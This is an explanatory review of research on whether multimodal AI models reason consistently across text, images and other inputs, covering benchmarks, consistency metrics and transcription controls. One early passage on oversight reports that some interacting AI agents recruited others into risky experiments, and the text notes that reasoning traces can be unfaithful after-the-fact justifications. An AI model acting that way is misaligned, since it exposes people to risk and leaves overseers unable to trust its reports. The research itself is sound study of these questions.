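# Testing whether AI reasoning holds up across text, images, speech and video

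## What does it mean for reasoning to hold across types of input?

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. Many such models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A question about sales figures might present them in text or in a bar chart. If both versions carry the same information, a model whose reasoning holds across types of input, or modalities, should reason equally well from either. This is hard to test because a trace can be good in one respect and bad in another, and an ordinary accuracy score measures only the final answer.

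### Reasoning traces and why people read them

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the trace as one of a model's two outputs. Given images *I*, a question *q* and a prompt *p* with an instruction to reason before answering, a model *M* produces *r*, *a* = *M*(*I*, *p*, *q*), where *r* is the trace and *a* is the final answer. If the instruction is to give only the answer, the model produces only *a*.

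In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that language models solved more reasoning problems when prompted to work in steps, and Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Researchers then applied the method to images, first through prompts and later through training on long reasoning traces, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Perception, Reason, Think, and Plan*.

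The most common reason to read a trace is to check an answer. Someone who sees the step "sales were 40 in 2024" can check it against the chart. If the answer is wrong, the trace may show where the error came in. Traces also help people oversee AI systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that traces give some insight into how AI agents think and what goals they have, but acknowledges that they represent the underlying process incompletely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the evaluator METR analyzed the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents and reported that some had recruited others into risky experiments.

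All these uses assume that the trace is reliably connected to how the model reached its answer. Training does little to guarantee this. Puduppully and colleagues note that prominent published recipes reward the model mainly for a correct final answer, whatever the trace contains.

Researchers may also have only a summary of a model's reasoning to score. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw trace from the provider's summary of it and from the explanation shown to the user. A summary may omit the original's hedging and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its o-series reasoning models expose only summaries. If a test scores steps from these models, a difference between two modalities could come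 from the summarizing rather than the reasoning.

### How an image or a sound enters a language model

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An image has to become vectors of the same kind before the model can use it.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common three-part arrangement. A vision encoder, a neural network trained separately on images, converts the picture into a grid of features. A small two-layer network then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token and projects it to the width of the language model's vectors. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the text. In the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any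 other token", in the words of *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

Sound reaches the language model in a similar way. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model whose audio encoder was originally part of the speech recognizer Whisper. A two-layer adapter connects the encoder to the language model. By contrast, the model in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) passes images and sound through one shared encoder and keeps only small components separate for each.

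Token counts help show how differently a model can receive the same content. *TLive-Omni* (2026) reports that, in a model built on Qwen3.5, an image of height *h* and width *w* becomes (*h*/32) × (*w*/32) visual tokens, so a chart of 480 by 640 pixels becomes 300. A sentence giving the same two sales figures needs perhaps twenty text tokens, one or more of which represent the number 40. If the chart has no printed values, none of its 300 tokens represents that number, and the model has to work it out from the height of a bar against an axis.

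Models process even words printed in an image differently from words given as text. In experiments for *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), words drawn in an image became decodable as words only from layer 24 of the language model, although the answer already drew on that part of the image from layer 14. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) studied PaliGemma-3B, a model with 18 layers. When they copied the internal states of image tokens from early layers into late ones, the model's output hardly changed, but doing the same with text tokens changed it drastically. They conclude that visual tokens arrive with much of their meaning in place, while the model builds up the meaning of text layer by layer. However, the same result would appear if the late layers made little use of image tokens, and the experiment covered only one small model.

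This is why nobody can assume that models reason as well from images as from text, though it doesn't prove that they must reason worse from images. Models often do score lower on the image version of a problem, a difference known as the modality gap.

### Four properties of a trace

Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 40 units in 2024 and 50 in 2025. The vertical axis has a gridline every 10 units, and the bars have no numbers printed on them. The question is by what percentage sales rose. The correct calculation is (50 − 40) ÷ 40, which gives 25%.

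The first property is that the answer is right. This is the easiest property to score, though it is harder than it looks. *HakushoBench* (2026), which presents a set of questions on charts and tables from Japanese government papers, reviews 50 answers by Gemini 3 Pro that the benchmark had marked wrong. In 13 cases the reference answer was ambiguous, and in 9 the automatic grader had made a mistake.

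The second property is that each step follows from the question and the steps before it. The third, grounding, is that what a step says about the image, sound or video is true. The fourth, faithfulness, is that the trace shows what actually decided the model's answer. Four possible traces for the shop's chart show how a trace can have some of the first three properties but not others.

| Values stated in the trace | Calculation | Answer | Right answer? | Steps follow? | Grounded? |
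|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80 and 100 | 20 ÷ 80 | 25% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 40 and 50 | 10 ÷ 50 | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| 40 and 48 | 8 ÷ 40 | 20% | No | Yes | No |

The trace with 80 and 100 reaches the right answer despite misreading the values. The model counted each gridline as 20 units instead of 10, which doubled both values, and the error canceled in the division. If the question had asked how many more units the shop sold, the same misreading would have produced 20 instead of 10.

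In the opposite case, the model reads the bars correctly but divides the change by 50, the later year's value, and gets 20%. The trace with 40 and 48 reaches the same wrong answer by misreading a bar and then calculating correctly. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures, but they need different fixes. A sharper image might correct the misread bar but wouldn't correct the divisor. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls the misread bar a perceptual failure, because the model didn't extract the evidence it needed. The wrong divisor is a process failure, because the model had the evidence but gave an answer that doesn't follow from it.

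Real models produce all of these patterns. In tests for *Chartography* (2026), a benchmark of professional charts, models often used the right curve, formula and procedure but misread one value. Such an error is easy to miss when reading the reasoning trace because most of the steps around it are correct.

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) give examples of correct answers with false descriptions of the image, and of wrong answers with accurate descriptions. They also measured how often the descriptions were false. Because labeling every sentence by hand is slow, they used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Model judges can also be wrong. In a study of software vulnerabilities by Li, Ma and colleagues, a jury of three OpenAI models had the reference answer but still unanimously accepted an analysis that human review rejected.

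On a set of perception questions called MMVP, the 7-billion-parameter model ThinkLite-VL answered 35.0% correctly, yet the judge found only 8.4% of its sentences about the images to be false. These figures are not directly comparable because one counts questions and the other counts sentences. When Uppaal and colleagues had a second model flag false sentences for rewriting, the share of false sentences fell, but accuracy did not reliably improve. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the second model, false sentences fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, false sentences fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%.

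Models can also reach right answers through invalid steps when the input is plain text. Puduppully and colleagues trained very small language models on synthetic arithmetic stories in which a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Results from such small models are weak evidence of how often current systems do the same, but they do show that images are not the only cause.

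### Faithfulness is not visible on the page

The table has no column for faithfulness because a reader cannot judge it from the words of a trace alone. Suppose the shop's chart is titled "Sales up by a quarter". A model might take its answer from the title and then write the first trace in the table, with both values read correctly and the right division. Every step would be true and valid, but the trace would leave out the title, which decided the answer. Another model might compute the answer from the bars and write the same trace.

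Uppaal and colleagues explain that a model's internal features can lead directly to an answer, through a familiar pattern or an expectation about what a given kind of chart usually shows, and that the reasoning trace then serves as a justification after the fact. They note that many evaluations assume instead that the features produce the trace and the trace produces the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues count a step as faithful only if the model's internal state encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Evidence for this has to come from interventions, such as planting a misleading cue and seeing whether the trace mentions it.

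A faithful trace can also be wrong. If the model did misread the second bar as 48 and used that number, the trace with 40 and 48 accurately describes a mistaken process. That makes it more useful for finding the mistake than a flawless trace that had nothing to do with the answer. Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" for what other papers call grounding, which can cause confusion. A trace that is faithful in their sense matches the image but may not reflect the model's own process.

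### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Reasoning holds fully across modalities when matched items, versions of one problem that carry the same information in different modalities, come out alike on all four properties. Equal accuracy is only loose evidence of the first property and doesn't test the other three. If a model gets 90 of 100 problems right as text and 90 right as charts, the ten failures may fall on different problems, so it may have solved as many as 20 problems in only one modality. It may also reach its correct answers in different ways. The model can copy 40 and 50 from the typed question, but some of its 90 correct chart answers may depend on misreadings that happened to cancel out. Multiple-choice questions can hide more of these differences, because a model that misreads 50 as 48 and calculates 20% will probably still pick the correct answer, 25%, if the other options are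 5% and 60%.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can score nearly the same while writing out very different amounts of reasoning. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 91.7% correctly from text and 91.0% from images of the same text, with replies averaging 8.7 and 3.5 words. After further training on its own step-by-step answers to other questions, it scored 91.2% and 91.6%, and its replies averaged more than 200 words in both modalities. Accuracy on these questions is therefore almost no guide to how much reasoning the model wrote down. The length of a reply doesn't measure its quality either. In the same study, another model wrote far more for images than for text on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, often because it copied out the question before answering.

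A model's ability to recover from a mistake in its reasoning trace can also depend on the type of input. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) placed a false statement in a model's trace, then supplied the true information either as an image or as an equivalent text description. On questions about everyday scenes, nine of ten models recovered significantly more often from the text, by 35.5 percentage points on average. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 95% of the time from text and 40% from images. A model could score as well on images as on text when its trace contains no planted error and still have this weakness, which would matter if it misread something early in a long trace.

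A fair comparison therefore needs to score each property separately. The grading instructions in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) do part of this, with separate labels for accurate visual claims, valid steps and the correct conclusion. Grounding is still harder with charts than with text, because estimating the height of a bar is much harder than copying a typed number. A lower grounding score on charts may reflect errors in reading the values, even if the model reasons well from the values it has.

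## Does a model answer the same problem equally well as text and as an image?

Most models that researchers have tested do somewhat better when a question is given as text than as an image, and they often answer the two versions differently. The hard part of building matched versions is making sure they carry the same information. The simplest way to do this is to put the words of a text question in an image.

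### The same words, typed and drawn

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models answer the same question equally well as text and as an image, using a benchmark called REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests). Each question appears as typed text, as a picture of the whole question, and in a mixed version. In the mixed version, only the answer options are typed for multiple-choice questions, and only the final question is typed for open questions. The rest is in a picture. Every prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step.

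The questions come from MMLU, ARC, a set of arithmetic word problems called GSM-Symbolic, and a new set of equation puzzles. A model could score lower on images because it misread them, so the researchers drew the words in clear black type on white and left out long questions and typeset formulas. They also had each model transcribe every picture in a separate run. The main results include only questions for which the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly. This check shows that a model can read the picture, but not that it read it correctly while solving the problem.

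A harder version, REST+, has 1,085 MMLU questions with ten pictures of each. Nine pictures cover every combination of three fonts and three resolutions, and the tenth has colored text. REST+ compares a model's answers to these pictures with its answer to the typed question, and leaves out the mixed version.

### Measuring consistency

Suppose a model gets ten questions, each in three versions. It solves six questions in every version and three in only some versions. It never solves the last question, and its answers differ between versions. REST's three metrics give the following results.

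| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) | Questions with the same answer in every version ÷ all questions | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) | Questions solved in some versions but not all ÷ questions solved in at least one version | 3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.33 |
| Max Modal Coverage (MMC) | Questions solved in at least one version ÷ all questions | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 |

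CFR leaves out the question that the model never solved, because failing in every version is a lack of ability rather than an inconsistency.

RER measures whether a model's answers match each other, not whether they are correct. If the model had given the same wrong answer to every version of the tenth question, its RER would have been 0.7, even though it would have solved no more questions. CFR and MMC would not have changed. The share of questions solved in every version is MMC × (1 − CFR), which here is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Any RER above that share comes from matching wrong answers.

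For weak models, shared errors can make up most of the score. On GSM-Symbolic, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had an RER of 20.3%. Its MMC was 16.0% and its CFR was 98.7%, so nearly all of its apparent consistency came from being wrong in the same way, and it solved only about 0.2% of the problems in all three versions.

### Results for 15 models

Averaged over the four sets of questions, RER ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini still failed at least one version of 8.7% of the questions it solved in another version. Misreading explains little of this inconsistency, because including the misread questions changed each model's RER by at most 1.6 percentage points.

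Accuracy alone would have hidden much of the inconsistency. On the equation puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.0% from text, 48.7% from images and 46.0% from the mixed version. It solved 71.3% of the puzzles in at least one version but only about 25% in all three. Larger models were not always more consistent. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had an RER of 83.7%, compared with 84.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

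Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a lower RER on REST+, the harder test, than its average on REST. Flash Lite's apparent gain in consistency is an artifact of the comparison, because REST+ uses only MMLU questions and leaves out the arithmetic and equation problems on which the model had done very badly in REST.

| Model | RER on REST, all questions sets | RER on REST, MMLU only | RER on REST+ |
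|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 85.8% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 84.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 83.3% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 74.9% | 63.8% |

Part of the fall comes from a model having more chances to contradict itself across ten pictures than across two. Checking that the model read the pictures correctly also matters more here. Claude Haiku 4.5 perfectly transcribed only 57.4% of the pictures at the lowest resolution, and including misread pictures would have lowered its RER on REST+ from 65.7% to 45.8%.

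The three most recent commercial models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so these results don't show what they could do with longer reasoning or what their successors can do. Some of the disagreement may also be unrelated to images, because a model can change its answer when someone slightly rewords a typed question, and RER doesn't separate this instability from an effect of modality.

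### Puzzles that models cannot have memorized

MMLU and ARC have been public as text for years. If a model remembers typed questions and their answers from training, its text score will be too high. The 150 equation puzzles, called SoEBench, were newly generated to rule this out. Each puzzle gives equations such as 2A + B = 15, in which the letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9, and asks for the value of a final expression. The few symbols are easy to read.

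The inconsistency persisted on the new puzzles, so memorized questions can't fully explain it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite transcribed every puzzle perfectly and solved 73.3% in at least one version, but its RER was only 13.3%.

The puzzle results only weakly support the researchers' other conclusion, that models inherently do better from text. Nine of the 15 models scored higher with text and six with images. One puzzle is worth about 0.7 percentage points, so several of these differences amount to one or two puzzles. The large differences went both ways. Gemma-3-12B scored 84.0% with text and 76.0% with images, while InternVL3-2B scored 14.0% with text and 33.3% with images.

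### Distance between text and image representations

Consistency may depend on how similarly a model represents the same content in different forms. Van Sprang and colleagues gave open models 1,000 photographs and the typed label of each. For each model, they averaged the vectors for each photograph into one vector and did the same for each label. They then counted how often the label vector closest in direction to a photograph's vector was the one for that photograph's label. Models that matched more pairs correctly also tended to have a higher RER. The pattern was similar when the image showed the written label instead of the object.

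This is a correlation across a small group of models, and a generally stronger model might do better on both measures. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, show why such correlations need care. They gave three models matched audio and image questions from the XModBench benchmark. A fixed offset between the audio and image vectors did not explain when a model's two answers differed. Another part of the model's internal state predicted disagreement, but changing that part left the answers almost the same.

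Changing the part that encoded the chosen answer had a much larger effect. When Cho and Park shifted it for only one modality, the two answers diverged, but when they made the same shift in both, the answers mostly still agreed. This shows that such a shift can cause disagreement, but not that it explains ordinary disagreements.

### A picture of words is not a diagram

One weakness of testing with rendered text is that a model that reads well can turn the image back into the typed question, which it can't do with a bar chart or a photograph. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, argue that such tests mainly measure how well a model recognizes symbols. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a newer test of this type, accuracy on knowledge questions fell by an average of 15.2 points when the text was shown as an image, but large or standard type nearly closed the gap. Researchers also disagree about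 how much of the gap comes from reading and how much from reasoning.

A small chess experiment by van Sprang and colleagues shows how much the kind of image can matter. They asked GPT-5-mini yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether two white pawns stood on the same row. It answered 96.4% correctly from a text description, 94.0% from a computer-drawn board and 61.5% from a photograph of a real board. Guessing would give about 50%. If the test had used only the drawn board, it would have shown little difference between text and images.

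### Problems with two notations

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) builds matched test items from subjects that already have both a written and a visual notation. A mathematical function can appear as a plot, a formula or a piece of code, and a network of points and lines can appear as a drawing, a table of connections or a story about roads between cities. The paper calls these versions isomorphic, meaning that each can be converted into the other without losing information. For science questions, one of the researchers described each figure by hand, because GPT-4's descriptions often added reasoning that helped solve the problem.

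Across 1,887 problems, Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 points lower when given images than when given text. The gap was 18.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. These models are long out of date, and the comparison favors text because it compares images with the best of several text versions.

Notation can matter as much as modality. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to identify the result of a chess game, it scored 54.3% from a picture of the final board, 50.4% from FEN (a line of characters that records a position) and 85.7% from PGN (which records the moves). However, PGN is not strictly equivalent to the picture, because a game's moves can't all be worked out from its final position.

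Tang and colleagues' benchmark, SEAM, has 3,200 multiple-choice questions in four subjects. Each subject has one pair of notations, and software converts each problem from one to the other. The results depend heavily on the subject, as these accuracies for two of the 21 models show.

| Subject | Text notation | Image | GPT-5, text and image | Claude Opus 4.1, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
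| Chess | FEN | Board | 71.0% and 74.6% | 80.6% and 71.8% |
| Chemistry | SMILES, a string for a molecule | Structural diagram | 91.0% and 75.8% | 94.5% and 85.1% |
| Music | ABC, letters for notes | Sheet music | 80.6% and 34.3% | 58.1% and 34.8% |
| Graphs | Table of connections | Points and lines | 79.1% and 68.4% | 97.4% and 39.4% |

Overall, GPT-5 scored 80.4% from text and 63.2% from images, and it chose the same option in both versions 62.7% of the time. Tang and colleagues compare this agreement with a chance baseline, which is how often two systems with the same accuracies would agree if each answered independently and picked evenly among the three wrong options when it was wrong. For GPT-5, the baseline is 0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) ÷ 3, or about 53%. The highest agreement possible with those accuracies is 82.8%, so GPT-5's agreement was closer to chance than to the maximum.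 The agreement above chance may come partly from questions that are easy or hard in any form.

The text notation can also bias these comparisons. Models often split FEN and SMILES strings into tokens that don't correspond to chess pieces or parts of a molecule. But when Tang and colleagues gave each chess piece its own token, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the clearer division helped, but that the model's unfamiliarity with it offset the benefit. The text and image versions also differ slightly in content. FEN records whether a player may still castle, which can't always be determined from a picture of the board, though Tang and colleagues say this affects very few questions.

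Giving a model both the text and the image doesn't reliably help. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reports little or no improvement over text alone on IsoBench. On the graph problems in SEAM, GPT-5's score rose from 79.1% with text alone to 99.9% with both, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 97.4% to 93.6%.

### Moving information from the text into the diagram

Geometry problems usually come with both words and a figure, and neither may contain the whole problem. In *MathVerse*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 2,612 problems in geometry and functions. They divided the information in the text into three types. Descriptions state what is plainly visible in the figure, such as the presence of a triangle. Properties, such as two lines being parallel, take more careful looking. Measurements are values, such as the size of an angle, that the original figure doesn't show.

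The table gives the share of correct final answers by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, and by college students on a sample of 788 problems.

| Version | Typed information, besides the question | Image | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Descriptions, properties, measurements | Figure | 54.7% | 71.2% |
| Text-lite | Properties, measurements | Figure | 41.4% | 70.9% |
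| Text-only | Descriptions, properties, measurements | None | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Vision-intensive | Measurements | Figure | 34.9% | 61.4% |
| Vision-dominant | Properties | Figure with measurements | 34.4% | 68.3% |
| Vision-only | None; the question is also in the image | Figure with measurements and properties | 31.6% | 66.7% |

The text-lite and vision-dominant versions are the most closely matched, because they differ only in where the measurements appear. Moving the measurements into the figure lowered GPT-4V's score by 7.0 points and the students' by 2.6. Removing the descriptions from the text-dominant version lowered GPT-4V's score by 13.3 points but the students' by only 0.3. The figure showed the same things as the descriptions, so GPT-4V had apparently been relying on the words.

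The students' scores also help check whether the versions are equivalent. Removing the properties from the text-lite version lowered the students' scores by 9.5 points, so some properties were probably hard to see in the figure. The same difficulty may explain part of a model's loss at that step. The students scored 41.7% on the text-only version, so the text doesn't fully replace the figure.

### Replacing words with pictures

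A newer method works on ordinary questions that have no figure or special notation. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in 1,516 MMLU questions with generated pictures of their meanings, so a picture of playing cards might replace "cards". All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. It averaged 10.1 points for models trained to reason and 25.5 for the others, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

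Two controls help explain the loss. Adding blank images to the typed questions changed accuracy by at most one point, so the longer input didn't cause the loss. The gap was much smaller when the researchers replaced the same words with images of the written words. Most of the loss therefore came from trouble recognizing what the pictures showed, which a test with rendered text would have missed.

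However, the pictures are not perfect equivalents. Two people identified the intended concept 92.0% and 89.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The average question contains 4.58 pictures, so if errors were independent, a person would misidentify at least one picture in roughly a third of the questions, although the surrounding words should often help.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer both from the original text and from captions of the pictures. When they filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, the gap for Gemini 3 Flash grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points, although the ranking of the nine models they compared stayed the same.

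The gap between a model's text and image performance on one kind of image may not predict its gap on another. Hua and colleagues compared eight models that had also been tested on SEAM. Models that scored well on one benchmark tended to score well on the other, with correlations of 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images. But the models' gaps on the two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

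## Is the problem reading the image or reasoning about it?

A model can score lower on the image version of a problem than on the text version because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly but reasons less well. When the image contains only printed words, researchers can tell these causes apart by having the model copy out the words and solve the problem from its own copy. In most of these tests, misreading explains little of the gap. Researchers disagree about what explains the rest, and much of the disagreement comes from how they word their prompts.

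### The transcription control

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, drew the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH-500 benchmark in black type on white. Each model solved the typed problems, the pictures of them, and its own transcriptions of the pictures, which it had made in a separate run. This last condition is the transcription control. It divides the total gap in accuracy into two parts:

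text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

The first part is the accuracy lost when the model's copy replaces the original, mainly through reading errors. The second is the accuracy lost when the model works from the picture instead of its own copy. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% from text, 76.4% from its transcriptions and 70.9% from images:

75.5 − 70.9 = (75.5 − 76.4) + (76.4 − 70.9)

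4.6 = −0.9 + 5.5

The first part is negative because the model did slightly better when working from its own copy than from the original, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By this measure, reading errors explain none of the gap. Three other models show much the same pattern.

| Model | Typed text | Own transcription | Image | Correct transcriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 90.0% |
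| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 96.7% |

Lau and colleagues call the second part the reasoning-access gap, because they think the model has the necessary ability but fails to apply it to images. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the values of *x* for which a fraction is defined. It copied the formula correctly from the image into its trace, but did not exclude the value that makes the denominator zero. It did exclude that value when the problem was typed.

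However, the second part includes any effect of working from a picture, and not all of these are failures of reasoning. As with the transcription check in REST, the model may still have misread a formula while solving the problem. Some errors are slips in stating the answer. Asked what power of 4 equals 8, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly worked out 3/2 from the image but gave 4^(3/2) as its final answer.

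Adding a picture may itself lower a model's score. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% with the typed problem alone and 73.1% with the picture added. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell further, from 50.9% to 43.3%. The typed text contained the whole problem, so neither model needed to read the picture. The prompt also changed slightly, though, because it introduced the typed problem as a description of the image.

Having a model transcribe and solve in a single reply is a poor substitute for the control, because the image is still in the input. In tests by van Sprang and colleagues, telling the model to transcribe first raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on equation puzzles by 10.1 points but lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's accuracy on MMLU by 13.1 points.

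### Correct transcriptions and wrong answers

Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to the image problems were on problems it had transcribed correctly. Judging by the full counts, this is only weak evidence against misreading.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcription | 351 | 133 | 484 |
| Incorrect transcription | 5 | 11 | 16 |

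The 92% is the share of wrong answers (133 of 144) that came on problems the model had transcribed correctly. But the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly (484 of 500), so if misreading had no effect, about 97% of the wrong answers would have come on correctly transcribed ones. The actual share is lower because the model did worse on the problems it misread, getting 69% of them wrong, compared with 27% of the others.

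The 133 wrong answers also include problems that the model can't solve in any form. It got about 122 of the 500 wrong from typed text. The argument therefore depends on the matched comparison between text, transcription and image. The counts do limit how much misreading could explain. If the model had solved all 11 problems that it both misread and got wrong, its image score would have been 73.4%, still below its text score.

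### Newer models

The gap remains in three newer and mostly much larger models. It is small on MATH-500, where they score close to the maximum, and wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH-500, text and image | GPQA Diamond, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9% and 93.8% | 82.0% and 77.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 96.7% and 94.0% | 76.1% and 66.0% |
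| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% and 94.2% | 73.9% and 65.6% |

Lau and colleagues compared only the typed and image versions for these models. Without a transcription control, misreading could explain part of the gap, especially on questions with formulas. They also limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

### Real documents, fonts and resolution

Sun and colleagues suspected that part of the gap arises because test images show plain type on a blank background, unlike most images of text that models process. They therefore also tested models on real documents. For QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, the models received the papers either as typed text or as images of the original pages. All five models in the main comparison did better with the images. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% with text to 77.3% with images, and Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 53.3% to 70.8%.

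Sun and colleagues suggest that models do well on real pages because their training data include many documents. But GPT-5.2 also scored 70.9% when the researchers turned the plain text of the same papers into images, so most of its gain didn't depend on the look of real pages. The typed version may have been unusually hard, perhaps because it was so long.

The results on Wikipedia pages are harder to interpret. On 100 questions from the SQuAD dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 95.0% with typed passages to 84.5% with screenshots, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 80.0% to 83.5%. However, the wording in the screenshots can differ from the older passages in SQuAD. When the researchers drew the original passages as images and typed the instructions, accuracy was 5.1 points higher on average than with typed text. The losses on screenshots may therefore come from the changed content.

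The two research groups disagree about how much fonts matter. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font or inverting the colors could shift accuracy by as much as 38 points, and that a handwriting font did the most harm. In the REST+ tests by van Sprang and colleagues, most models' accuracy differed by less than two points between fonts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy while the other group measured consistency. That can't be the whole explanation, because van Sprang and colleagues also measured accuracy when they compared fonts.

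Other differences between the experiments are more likely causes. Van Sprang and colleagues used two ordinary fonts and a cursive one, tested only MMLU questions, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Sun and colleagues used a different handwriting font, included arithmetic and programming problems, and didn't ask for reasoning. Illegible handwriting isn't an obvious explanation, because two models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong when transcribing the handwriting in a check of 50 questions from each of three benchmarks.

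Resolution mattered in both studies. Most of the models Sun and colleagues tested kept their accuracy at half the normal resolution but lost it quickly below that. In REST+, GPT-5-mini's answers matched across versions for 83.6% of questions at the highest resolution and 71.5% at the lowest. More surprisingly, most models did better on colored text than on black.

### Answers without working

In a March 2026 paper, later revised, Sun and colleagues tested seven models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of input. They concluded that the gap arises mainly because models reason less when the input is an image. Their most striking evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems.

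| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 93.6% | 78.0% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| Image of the problem and instruction | 30.7% | 42.5% | 94.9% | 96.5% |
| Image of the problem, typed instruction | 39.6% | 49.5% | 4.5% | 85.1% |
| Image, with transcription and solution in one reply | 56.9% | 73.9% | 66.4% | 77.9% |
| Own transcription, in a separate prompt | 94.8% | 87.9% | 96.1% | 68.2% |

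Qwen3-VL-8B lost 62.9 points when the whole prompt was an image, and recovered them all when it worked from its own transcription. With the image prompt, its average reply shrank from 617 characters to 32, which leaves room for little more than the answer. One problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour. When the problem was given as text, the model worked out the remaining time and distance and correctly answered 6. When it was given as an image, the model replied with only a wrong answer, 12.

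Not every model shows this collapse. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher from images than from text, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored almost the same from both. GPT-5.2's results also show that the transcription control can fail. The model scored only 68.2% from its own transcriptions, so the formula would attribute a loss of about 28 points to reading. But the model scored 96.5% directly from the images, so it could clearly read them. The transcriptions may have lost part of the instructions or changed the format in a way that spoiled the answers.

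Sun and colleagues classified 5,245 of the models' errors by type. GPT-5.2 proposed categories from a sample, human reviewers checked every proposed change, and a human expert grouped the results into the final categories. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with text input and 16.7% with image input, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. The researchers conclude that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppresses the step-by-step work that would catch calculation errors.

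The classification only weakly supports this conclusion. The increase in calculation errors was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the same models on the same benchmarks. The number of reasoning errors can also rise while their share of all errors stays the same. Qwen3-VL-8B got 6% of GSM8K problems wrong from text and 69% from images, so if the same share of its errors were reasoning errors, it would have made about eleven times as many of them from images. The evidence from reply lengths is stronger, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully establish the cause.

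### Do the prompts explain the disagreement?

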